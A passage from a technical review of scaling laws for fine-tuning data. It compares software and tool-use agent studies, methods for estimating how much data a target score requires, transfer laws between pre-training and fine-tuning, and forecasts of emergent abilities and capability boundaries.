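The agent software connects the model to its tools and determines how it can search, edit and run code. Changing it can shift a score by as much as several doublings of data would. Zeng and colleagues list a rival model, SWE-smith-LM-32B, at 40.2% in the SWE-agent program. They also write that their own model, Skywork-SWE, beats it by 6.8 points with a score of 38.0%. That implies a score of about 31% for the rival, presumably from a new test in OpenHands. Raising the turn limit from 10 to 100 also increased the share of tasks Skywork-SWE solved from 28.2% to 38.0%.

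Better teachers probably explain part of the difference between the studies, since the later ones had much stronger models to imitate. The teacher may also limit how far a curve can rise. OpenSWE's larger model reached 66.0% by imitating GLM-4.7, which scored 66.2% when *SWE-Master* tested it in different software. But a model can outscore its teacher. SWE-Dev's 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% after training on trajectories from DeepSeek-V3, which Zeng and colleagues list at 32.4%.

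The source of the tasks can matter more than their number. When Fu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on an older collection of tasks, SWE-rebench, it scored 50.2% in SWE-agent, compared with 62.4% when trained on OpenSWE's tasks. Trained on both collections, it scored 61.4%, slightly less than with OpenSWE alone. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 68.0% with both, two percentage points more than with OpenSWE alone.

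Filtering also shifts the curves. In *SWE-Master*, dropping the tasks that the teachers always or never solved raised the score from 54.2% to 57.8%. Wang and colleagues had a language model compare each proposed fix with the true one and discarded about 35% of the trajectories, with almost no change in the score. That filter shifts the whole curve of score against number of trajectories left by about 0.6 doublings, even though neither the model nor the tasks have improved.

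Adding data can make an agent worse. Pan and colleagues added 868 successful trajectories from their own fine-tuned agent to the 491 from stronger teachers, and the score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. A curve of score against number of trajectories would show a drop as the data more than doubled, but it would not show the change of teacher, which is the obvious explanation.

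### Tool-using agents and the variety of their data

If quantity alone predicts so little across studies, a useful law would also have to include what the data contains. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) fits such a law to 849 fine-tuned models, far more than any of the software studies trained.

A language model wrote 64 simulated apps for activities such as shopping, messaging and managing money. Each app has a database and tools for reading and changing it. The median app has 144 tools. The agent completes a task, such as returning an order, by writing code that calls the tools, and a program checks the final state of the database. A teacher model, GLM-5.2, supplied one successful trajectory per task. The students were Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

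The experiments varied four quantities:

- $A$, the number of apps;
- $T$, the number of tasks per app;
- $S$, the number of different starting databases for each task;
- $D$, the amount of irrelevant data in each database, which the agent has to ignore.

The number of training examples is $N=A\times T\times S$. Changing $D$ makes the examples harder without adding any.

The best mixture depended on the size of the dataset. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 apps gave the highest scores with 64 to 512 tasks, while 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. One starting database per task was best up to about 512 examples, two from there to about 4,096, and four beyond that. Adding irrelevant data also helped most when there were many tasks. The curves for few apps levelled off at lower scores, but not because the tasks had exhausted what the apps could do. Even with 1,024 tasks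 per app, the tasks used a median of only 51% of an app's tools.

These results fit an earlier finding from SWE-Gym. Pan and colleagues compared random trajectories with sets that had one trajectory per task or came from only a few code repositories, and concluded that a lack of variety was not yet limiting their agents' performance. They had at most 491 trajectories, a range in which Szot and colleagues found that concentrating on a few apps works best. It would be a mistake to apply Pan and colleagues' conclusion to a dataset a hundred times larger.

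The law multiplies a ceiling by the fraction of it that the agent has reached:

$$\hat P=\sigma\big(c_0+c_A\log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0+b_T\log_2 T\big)^{\nu},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The first factor is the ceiling, which rises with the number of apps, the number of databases per task and the amount of irrelevant data. The second factor approaches 1 as the number of tasks per app grows, so adding tasks to the same apps moves the agent towards the ceiling without raising it.

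An invented case shows how the parts interact. Suppose the ceiling is 43% with 8 apps and 71% with 64, with one database per task and a fixed amount of irrelevant data, and set $b_0=-3$, $b_T=0.7$ and $\nu=1$:

| Total tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| 512 | 33% | 21% | 33% |
| 4,096 | 41% | 55% | 55% |
| 32,768 | 42% | 69% | 69% |

The developer would report saturation with 8 apps, but the same law gives an S-curve with 64. A developer who picks the better mixture at each size would see nearly equal gains up to 4,096 tasks and might well call the curve log-linear.

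To test predictions, Szot and colleagues held out the quarter of runs that used the most training compute, up to 16 times as much as any run in the fit. The composition law's average error was 0.0285, against 0.1706 for a law based only on the number of tasks. The scale runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the best score by any model in the study, so the errors are about 3% and 17% of that range. The composition law has only one more free parameter, which can't account for a sixfold difference in error.

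However, this comparison slightly favors the composition law. The runs used many different recipes by design, and a law based only on the number of tasks must predict the same score for all recipes of the same size. Its large error shows that quantity predicts scores poorly when the recipe varies. A developer who kept the recipe fixed and fitted a curve to quantity alone could get an error well below 0.1706.

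The law can never predict an agent better than the best one in the study, because both factors are at most 1, and 1 stands for the best score already observed. This limit doesn't matter for choosing a training mixture, but it rules out forecasts of new records. Half of the score came from apps generated by the same pipeline as the training data, though the agents had not trained on those apps. Szot and colleagues caution that the law may not transfer to other pipelines.

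A direct comparison supports the advice about variety, at least for smaller models. Both training mixtures had 32,768 tasks, but one used 32 apps with 1,024 tasks each, while the other used 64 apps with 128 tasks each, four databases per task and more irrelevant data. On AppWorld, an outside test of everyday tasks across nine apps, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% with the more varied mixture and 38.4% with the other. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 56.2% and 53.0%, and the 27-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3 points from the added variety. This gives some support to the argument in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that agents need new environments, not just more trajectories, to cope with unfamiliar ones.

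Whether the agents had saturated depended on the test. Szot and colleagues also trained on their full collection, which had 14 times as many tasks, for four passes instead of one. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the score changed as follows:

| Test | 32,768 varied tasks | Full collection | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 56.2% | 77.0% | 5.5 |
| BFCL, sequences of tool calls | 49.9% | 53.6% | 1.0 |
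| ASTRA-Bench, requests that depend on personal data | 75.5% | 76.8% | 0.3 |
| Unseen apps from the same pipeline | 63.0% | 64.0% | 0.3 |

The extra passes account for an unknown part of these gains. Even so, a developer who tested only on unseen apps from the same pipeline would conclude that the agent had stopped improving, while its AppWorld score was still rising by more than 5 points per doubling. On those unseen apps, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 56.0% to 53.0%, but the set has only 100 tasks, so the drop may be due to chance.

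By contrast, training on an outside collection, Nemotron-Agentic, lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's AppWorld score from 26.4% to 20.8%. The collection has 335,000 trajectories, about ten times as many as the varied mixture, in which a language model invented the tools' responses. Szot and colleagues attribute the poor result to the collection's short, simple tasks.

### Looking for an upward bend

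Among software agents, SWE-Dev provides the best candidate for a steepening curve. Trained only on successful trajectories, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.2% with 1,000 of them, 18.0% with 2,000 and 21.2% with 2,300. The score rose 1.8 points over the first doubling of the data and 3.2 points over the next fifth of a doubling, a rate of about 16 points per doubling.

A bend that sharp is probably an accident. The last score comes from a separate experiment, and 3.2 points is 16 tasks out of 500, not much more than the sampling error on the difference between two scores. The starting point is also uncertain. In a related test, Wang and colleagues began with a model that already solved 13.6% of tasks, and 900 successful trajectories raised its score to 15.9%. If the run with 1,000 trajectories started from the same model, its position on the data axis doesn't include any earlier training.

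Wang and colleagues also report a "sharper improvement" for their 32-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one, by which they seem to mean a line with a larger slope rather than one that bends upward.

The tool-use results suggest a more plausible way for an agent's curve to steepen. When a mixture with more apps overtakes one with fewer, its curve is rising faster where they cross. If a developer switches mixtures there, the gain per doubling will jump, even if both curves are flattening. In the invented example above, a developer who moved from 8 apps to 64 just after the curves crossed would go from a nearly flat curve to a steep one.

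Such a bend would be real and useful, but it would come from the added variety. Extrapolating it assumes that the developer will keep finding new apps, repositories or kinds of task at the same pace. Once the supply ran out, more trajectories would only bring the agent closer to the performance ceiling of the last data mixture.

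## Estimating how much data a target score would take

Published curves run from data to score, but a developer setting a budget has to go the other way. The model scores 40%, the product needs 60%, and someone has to decide how many examples to buy. If a log-linear curve gains $b$ points with each tenfold increase in data, going from a score of $P$ to a target of $P^*$ multiplies the data by

$$m=10^{(P^*-P)/b}.$$

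If the score rises 10 points per tenfold increase in data, closing a 20-point gap takes 100 times the current data. At 8 points it takes about 316 times, and at 12 points about 46 times. A 20% error in the slope, which would be hard to see on a plot, therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two or three.

The error in the data estimate grows with the distance to the target score, because an error in the slope changes the exponent. For a target of 80%, the same three slopes give about 100,000, 10,000 and 2,200 times the current data.

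Slopes are often known too imprecisely to give a narrow estimate of the data needed. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five dataset sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 16,000 examples, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. The fitted slope then has a standard error of 2.1 points per tenfold increase in data. If the fitted slope is 10, the range within two standard errors is 5.8 to 14.2. A 20-point gain would take about 2,800 times the current data at the lowest slope in that range and 26 times at the highest. Quadrupling the dataset size at each step instead, from 1,000 to 256,000 examples, would halve the standard error.

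If the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in data, a two-point error in the current score also changes the estimate by a factor of 1.6. The last measured score may be high by chance, so it is better to start from the fitted line's value at the same amount of data.

### Inverting the other curves

The other formulas can be solved for the data multiple in the same way:

| Curve | Multiple of the current data |
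|---|---|
| Power law in accuracy, $P=cD^k$ | $\left(P^*/P\right)^{1/k}$ |
| Power law with a ceiling, $P=A-C/D^{\beta}$ | $\left(\dfrac{A-P}{A-P^*}\right)^{1/\beta}$ |
| Log-sigmoid from $P_0$ to $A$ | $\left(\dfrac{P^*-P_0}{P-P_0}\cdot\dfrac{A-P}{A-P^*}\right)^{1/B}$ |

Suppose the model scored 30% after 1,000 examples and 40% after 10,000, and the target is 60%. Each curve below passes exactly through both measurements, and the S-curves start from zero:

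| Curve | Multiple of 10,000 | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in accuracy | 26 | 260,000 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 69 | 690,000 |
| Log-linear | 100 | 1 million |
| Power law in error, ceiling 100% | 430 | 4.3 million |
| S-curve, ceiling 65% | 1,700 | 17 million |
| S-curve, ceiling 55% | – | never |

The estimate depends most on the ceiling, $A$. As $A$ falls towards the target, $A-P^*$ approaches zero and the data required grows without limit. Lowering the ceiling from 65% to 61% raises the requirement from 1,700 to about 124,000 times the current data, and at 60% no amount is enough. Khatri and colleagues found that fitted ceilings varied by about two points between repeats of one run, so data estimates are unreliable for targets within a few points of the ceiling. If the plateau that *SWE-Master* reports near 58% is real, more samples of the same kind would never take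 that agent to 65%.

### How far estimates missed for image models

*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of estimate on image classification, object detection and segmentation, which labels every part of an image. It compared four formulas, including a power law, a logarithm and an arctan curve that levels off.

An image classifier needed 900,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to results from up to 600,000 pictures predicted the accuracy at 900,000 with errors of only 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of pictures needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. With only 125,000 pictures to fit, the arctan curve predicted accuracy best by far, with a typical error of 3 points against 24 for the power law. But it estimated that the classifier would need about 4.5 million pictures,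 five times the actual number. The curve is nearly flat near the target, so a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a large error in the estimated number of pictures.

Most of the other estimates were too low. Mahmood and colleagues simulated a developer who buys data, refits the curve and buys again, for up to five rounds. They also tried a correction, which was to aim a fixed number of points above the target. They set this margin on one dataset, CIFAR-10, as the smallest that would have met every target there. The table gives the data collected as a multiple of the data needed, using the power law and taking the worst shortfall across targets:

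| Dataset | One round | Five rounds | One round, corrected | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classification | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-100, classification | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| VOC, detection | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
| BDD100K, segmentation | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes, segmentation | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

The correction worked well with five rounds but was erratic with one, probably because a fixed margin in points requires a different amount of extra data on each curve. On a log-linear curve, aiming 3 points higher doubles the data needed if the slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in data, but multiplies it by 32 if the slope is 2 points.

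Buying data in rounds lets a developer correct an estimate that was too low, but not one that was too high, because the developer has already paid for the extra data. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned image models on 16 classification datasets, the ordinary power law gave estimates more than 1,000 times too high on three of them, and allowing five rounds made no difference. They propose limiting each purchase to the size at which three standard deviations of the predicted accuracy reach five points.

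Mahmood and colleagues also fitted eight formulas and took the lowest and highest estimates as bounds. For image classification, the true requirement lay between the bounds more than 80% of the time. For 3D object detection, it did so 88% of the time when they started from a tenth of the data, but the bounds ran from 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement. A range that wide is hard to budget with, though it is still more useful than a single estimate with no indication of the uncertainty.

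### Choosing how much risk to take

A developer who buys the median estimate of the data required will fall short about half the time. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022), Mahmood and colleagues weigh the cost of extra data against the penalty for missing the target. They refit the curve to resampled measurements to get a distribution of data requirements. If the developer can buy only once and accepts a risk $\varepsilon$ of falling short, the right amount is the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of that distribution.

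In the first example, with a slope of 10 and a standard error of 2.1, the median estimate was 100 times the current data. Limiting the risk of missing the target score to 10% takes about 550 times the current data, even if the curve really is log-linear.

On ImageNet with one round of buying, this method missed the target in 37% of cases, compared with 99% for a plain power law. With five rounds, the figures were 2% and 56%. On BDD100K with one round, it reduced misses from 77% to 12%, but in the cases that succeeded, the developer bought on average about three times as much new data as necessary.

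Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, try to avoid tracing a curve for each new task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, mostly classification and question answering, with 50 to 5,000 examples. For a new task, their method takes 32 labelled examples on which the model has low confidence and measures whether they would push its weights in similar directions. The more they agree, the faster the model tends to learn the task. The method converts this agreement into a predicted curve

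$$f=x^{p},$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of the data size, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $f$ is the share of the gap to human-level performance that the model has closed. The curve is log-linear if $p=1$. If $p>1$, the model improves slowly at first and makes most of its gains near the end of the range, so the task takes more data to learn.

For a target of 90% of human-level performance, labelling all 5,000 examples at the start wasted about 2,600 labels per task on average. Adding data step by step wasted none but took five extra training runs. Je and Raffel's method wasted about 700 labels and took one extra run.

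But the formula assumes that every task reaches the top of its curve within 5,000 examples. On MMLU and a set of medical entrance questions, the model was still below about 75% of human-level performance after 10,000 examples. The formula still gives a finite estimate for such tasks, so it can't show whether scores will level off below the target.

### Reporting a range

A developer who has run the held-out test can turn its results into a data estimate as follows:

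1. Solve every formula that passed the test for the target score.
2. Do the same for each refit to resampled runs, and count a refit whose ceiling is below the target as "never" instead of discarding it.
3. For each formula, report the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of refits that never reach the target.
4. Put the largest measured dataset beside the range, so that readers can see how far it extrapolates.
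5. If the low end is affordable and the high end isn't, buy one or two more doublings and refit before committing to the rest.

Averaging the estimates is a mistake because one very large value can dominate the average. In the example with scores of 30% and 40%, if all six curves had passed, the report should give a range of 260,000 to 17 million examples, say that the target may never be reached, and state that the measurements only went up to 10,000 examples.

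### Whether the data can be had

An estimate of 17 million examples is of little use if nobody can produce them. For software agents, producing even a few thousand takes a lot of work. Zeng and colleagues began with 146,568 code changes from GitHub. Only 23,389 came from projects that their setup could install, and 10,169 of those passed the tests that made them usable as tasks.

A range of strong models then attempted the tasks, and the successful trajectories were kept. Success rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash (about 28 attempts per usable trajectory) to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 5). The published rates imply roughly 70,000 attempts for 8,447 successes, an overall success rate of about 12%.

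Raising the agent's score from 38% to 60% with more data of the same kind would take about 830,000 trajectories at 3.3 points per doubling, 170,000 at 5.0, or 36,000 at 10.4, using the slopes worked out earlier. At a 12% success rate, collecting 830,000 successful trajectories would take about seven million attempts. That is also around 80 successes for each existing task, so the developer would need many new tasks to keep the data varied.

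Better teacher models raise the success rate. On the tasks that Zeng and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 12.9% of the time and a later version 17.5%, though the models did not all attempt the same subset. In *Polar* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B produced 504 usable trajectories from 1,638 attempts, or 30.8%. This took about 64 GPU-hours, which is under eight minutes per usable trajectory. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, and it varied from above 50% in some code repositories to below 20% in others.

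Raising the success rate from 20% to 100% would cut the number of attempts per trajectory fivefold, enough to offset only 2.3 doublings of the data. After that, savings have to come from reducing the resources that each attempt or task requires.

Building tasks itself takes a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues built 45,320 software environments on a 64-node cluster and kept about 10,000 after filtering for quality. *WorkFactory* (2026), which builds tasks from professional work, used an average of 11.7 million model tokens per attempted task before any teacher model tried to solve it. At that rate, 100,000 attempted tasks would take more than a trillion tokens.

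The examples that are easiest to collect may also be less useful. In the data for *SWE-Master*, success rates fell as the number of turns rose, so collecting a long successful trajectory tends to take more attempts and more computing per attempt. Keeping only successes therefore favours easier tasks. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) adds trajectories for problems that the teacher would have failed to solve unaided. A model trained on its full dataset scored 8.0 points higher than one trained on a random subset the size of the ordinary, success-only set. Because the subset was random, its trajectories were about as hard on average as those in the full dataset, so the gain came from having more of them.

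### Exponentially rising costs

On a log-linear curve, each gain of the same number of points multiplies the total cost of the data by the same factor. If examples cost $1 each and a tenfold increase in data adds 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples costs $9,000, the next 10 points cost $90,000, and the 10 after that cost $900,000.

Some critics of AI scaling point out that a logarithmic axis makes exponential growth in computing power look like steady progress. Computer scientists usually take such growth as a sign of brute force. Kaplan and colleagues' power law for loss is less severe in principle, since the compute needed grows as a power of the quality wanted. But that power is about 20, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every score without changing the shape of the curve.

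The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning data, but the starting amounts are far smaller, so there is more room to increase them at low cost. Data can also run out in a way that compute doesn't. A developer can sometimes raise the slope by choosing better or more varied examples.

A steady decline in the price of examples can offset the exponential growth in the number needed, though a single price drop only shifts the cost curve. If the price halves every year, a fixed annual budget buys twice as many examples each year. At 10 points per tenfold increase in data, that adds about 3 points a year, so closing a 20-point gap would take between six and seven years without any increase in spending.

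Another reply is that value may grow faster than the score. Twenty points could turn an unusable product into one that replaces a lot of paid work. If one more point is worth $v$ and one more example costs $c$, it pays to keep buying on a log-linear curve until the dataset reaches

$$D=\frac{b}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{v}{c}.$$

With $b=10$, a value of $10,000 per point and a cost of $1 per example, the best size is about 43,000 examples. Doubling the value of a point or halving the cost of an example doubles the best size and adds 3 points to the score.

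Both replies can therefore be right, but only within limits, because $v/c$ has to rise tenfold to justify each further 10 points. In the earlier calculation for 20-step tasks, the data grew a thousandfold, while the number of extra tasks finished per added point of step accuracy rose only by a factor of about 3.4. Most of the rise in $v/c$ would have to come from cheaper examples or from finished tasks becoming more valuable.

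## Forecasting later models and wider capability trends

All the estimates so far are for a fixed base model. But by the time a developer has collected a million examples, a better base model may well be available. A better base model shifts the whole data curve, so forecasting its performance also requires measuring how pre-training changes the benefit of fine-tuning data.

### How pre-training moves the data curve

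In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Danny Hernandez and colleagues expressed the benefit of pre-training as an amount of fine-tuning data. They asked how much extra data a model trained only on the fine-tuning data would have needed to match a pre-trained one. This "effective data transferred" followed

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,a}\,N^{\,b},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $N$ is the number of parameters.

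A pre-trained model therefore behaves like one trained from scratch on $D_F+D_T$. If $a$ is 0.2, for example, the total grows only as $D_F^{0.2}$ while $D_T$ is much larger than $D_F$, so the loss falls with a fifth of the exponent it would have from scratch. Once $D_F$ overtakes $D_T$, the full exponent applies. This is one possible explanation for the flat start and later steepening that Lin and colleagues measured. It also means that a larger model, which transfers more, starts with a lower loss but stays on the shallow part of the curve for longer.

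Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, points out that Hernandez and colleagues studied only transfer from English to Python and did not vary the amount of pre-training. Barnett varied it, using a formula from earlier work on images:

$$L(p,f)=\left(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G\right)f^{-\beta}+E.$$

Here $p$ is the number of pre-training steps, $f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $E$ is the floor. $G$ is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that remains however long pre-training continues.

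Barnett fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on subsets of five datasets, for 750 runs in all. The last checkpoint came from step 143,000 of pre-training. The last two columns below, calculated from the fitted values, give the share of the removable loss (the loss above $E$) that would disappear if pre-training continued from that step without limit, or if the fine-tuning data doubled.

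| Dataset | $A$ | $G$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $E$ | Unlimited pre-training | Twice the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 285 | 2.57 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.54 | 2% | 8% |
| Mathematics papers | 318 | 0.17 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.76 | 20% | 4% |
| Statistics textbook | 177 | 1.31 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.37 | 7% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 181 | 0.60 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.37 | 18% | 10% |
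| House cat genome | 44 | 0.55 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 2% | 15% |

Unlimited pre-training would be equivalent to less than a quarter of one doubling of the fine-tuning data for the invented biographies, and to about five doublings for the mathematics papers. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spend more on fine-tuning data when the transfer gap is large, and more on pre-training when it is small.

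The size of the gap depends on more than how unfamiliar the data is. Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome but found a small one, probably because the sequence has little structure that any model could learn. The Enron emails were part of Pythia's pre-training data, yet their gap is larger than that of the mathematics papers, which appeared after that data was collected.

In Barnett's formula, better pre-training reduces the removable loss by the same proportion at every dataset size and does not change $\beta$. The joint law that Google researchers fitted to translation and summarisation is similar in this respect. If this held for a new base model, a developer could measure the full curve on the old model and then estimate the new model's curve from one or two runs.

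The evidence for using the formula to forecast later models is thin. Barnett varied how long a single model had trained, not its size or its training text, and suggests only tentatively that larger models may have smaller gaps. The fine-tuning sets had at most about 1,100 examples. The formula also doesn't allow for a flat stretch at the start of the curve, so it would fail if the new model's curve had one.

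### Predicting an ability before it appears

Transfer laws need a task on which current models already improve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case where every available model still scores at chance when given only a few worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). They asked how much better a model would have to be for few-shot prompting to work.

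Their method relies on the finding that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than few-shot prompting does. They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and plotted task score against pre-training loss. Few-shot scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to a certain value, then rose. Scores after fine-tuning followed the same pattern but began to rise at a higher loss, and more fine-tuning data raised that starting point further. Models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss had similar scores, both before and after fine-tuning, so they could use checkpoints from one run in place of separately trained models.

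Snell and colleagues describe each curve as a flat line followed by a rising one:

$$\text{score}=A\,\max(L_0-L,\,0)+B.$$

$L$ is the model's pre-training loss, $B$ is the score before the ability appears and $L_0$ is the onset. They then let the onset depend on the number of fine-tuning examples:

$$L_0(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

After fitting all the parameters together, they set $D$ to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt. This gives the pre-training loss at which a model should show the ability without any fine-tuning.

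This is an extrapolation towards less data, and it depends on the shape of the curve as much as a forecast towards more data does. Suppose the onset is at a loss of 2.22 with 500 examples and 2.45 with 5,000. If $\alpha=1$ (log-linear), the predicted onset for a five-example prompt is 1.76. If $\alpha=2$, it is 1.98. At 1,600 examples the two curves differ by only 0.01, which would be very hard to measure. Snell and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the smallest datasets that still showed an onset, often a few hundred examples.

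They tested the method on four benchmarks where the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had gained the ability by the end of training. They fitted the law only to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true onset in loss. With all of those checkpoints, it succeeded on all four. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how far ahead it could still work:

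| Benchmark | What it tests | Furthest successful prediction, in pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times ahead |

Predictions from still weaker checkpoints failed, some by a wide margin. Even within the range, one GSM8K prediction fell just outside the tolerance, although the predictions on either side of it succeeded.

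The tolerance of 0.1 in loss is large compared with how far ahead the method predicts. For Llama 2, Snell and colleagues equate a 0.15 drop in loss with growth from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, a 0.1 drop corresponds to a nearly threefold increase in model size. Most of their errors were well below 0.1, but a CommonsenseQA prediction that barely met the tolerance could be off by more than the distance it predicted ahead. By comparison, OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, on tasks where smaller models were already improving.

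The method was good enough to compare two pre-training datasets. OpenLLaMA's first and second versions differ mainly in their training text, and the law correctly predicted from small models that the second version would reach the onset on MMLU earlier. The two versions' training losses were not comparable, so Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on a third body of text.

They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% with few-shot prompting. Fine-tuned versions did better, and the law predicted a few-shot onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta had released no Llama 2 model of that size, so they could not check the forecast. A later model from another series could not confirm or refute it, because different training text alone could change the onset.

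*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) confirms the shift across many more model series, but not the forecasts. On MMLU, the onset fell by a factor of 23, from $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations of pre-training compute with no task examples to $5.6\times10^{20}$ after 64,000 examples. It fell about fivefold between 6,400 and 16,000 examples but only twofold between 16,000 and 64,000, so a forecaster with two or three data sizes could easily get $\alpha$ wrong.

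Nobody has fully explained why the onset moves. Snell and colleagues found that LoRA, even at rank 1, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Training a short prefix to the prompt or increasing the number of worked examples from none to five barely moved it. Changing the model's weights therefore seems to matter, but fine-tuning could be either hastening a change that further pre-training would bring or drawing out something already in the model. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may not carry over to models with a different architecture or models trained to imitate others. It may also work less well for agents, whose tasks combine many skills that a single fine-tuning set would have to teach together.

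### How regular the trends are across models

Once a task is past its onset, forecasters usually hope for a simple relationship between scale and score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often one exists. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study of pre-training, in which score should be a straight line once the loss has gone through a fixed transformation:

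$$\text{score}=a\,e^{cL}+b.$$

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted this closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

This percentage comes from trends plotted against pre-training loss, for models that were not fine-tuned on the tasks, so it is not the chance that a fine-tuning data curve will be log-linear. Some of the failures also reflect the measurements more than the task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, and three had a visibly different trend there. One of them, BoolQ, seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in the first study but rose cleanly in the second, and the two studies gave the models different numbers of answer options.

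The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a set of questions about conversations, models trained on one body of text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when loss was measured on web pages, but more slowly when it was measured on computer code. A forecaster who borrows a published trend therefore has to reproduce at least part of it in their own setting first.

Another source of irregularity, which forecasters can address, is that training prepares some models for the test more than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. By then, developers had begun to add question-and-answer data to pre-training or to choose training text by its effect on benchmarks.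 This is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions, but it makes the models hard to compare.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests. Older models gained far more, and some rose from random guessing to well above it.

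Two further experiments support their explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models on the same kinds of data recreated a lead of about the same size, and giving both groups more of that data removed it. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no real advantage when scored by the probability they assigned to each answer. They led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does, apparently because they had become better at multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

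Giving the models the same fine-tuning also made the trend across them more regular. Among the older models, a log-linear fit of MMLU score against pre-training compute had an $R^2$ of 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.95 after 64,000 examples. This shows that much of the earlier scatter came from different amounts of practice. The fitted line applies only to models fine-tuned this way, and would overestimate the score of a later model used without that fine-tuning.

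Base models also differ in how many examples resembling the fine-tuning data they have already seen. Developers seldom disclose this, which makes the models' data curves hard to compare. If a new base model starts higher and gains less per doubling of the data than the old one, fine-tuning may be approaching a limit, or the new model may have already seen similar examples.

### Boundaries on what fine-tuning can reach

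Researchers can also fit a trend to the scores of models that other people have released. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) called such trends observational scaling laws. Fitting one costs much less than training a series of models, but the released models differ in many ways besides scale, so an average trend combines models with good and bad fine-tuning.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted the top of the range instead. From several thousand fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models, they estimated the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute $C$. An S-curve described this boundary well:

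$$q(C)=y_0+\frac{S}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_{10}C)}}.$$

At $10^{24}$ operations, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasted by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But a share two points below 98% would mean that 4% of new models beat the boundary, twice the 2% it allows for. The tests covered only levels of compute that both periods shared, so they did not show whether the S-curve can predict the scores of models with more compute than any earlier model.

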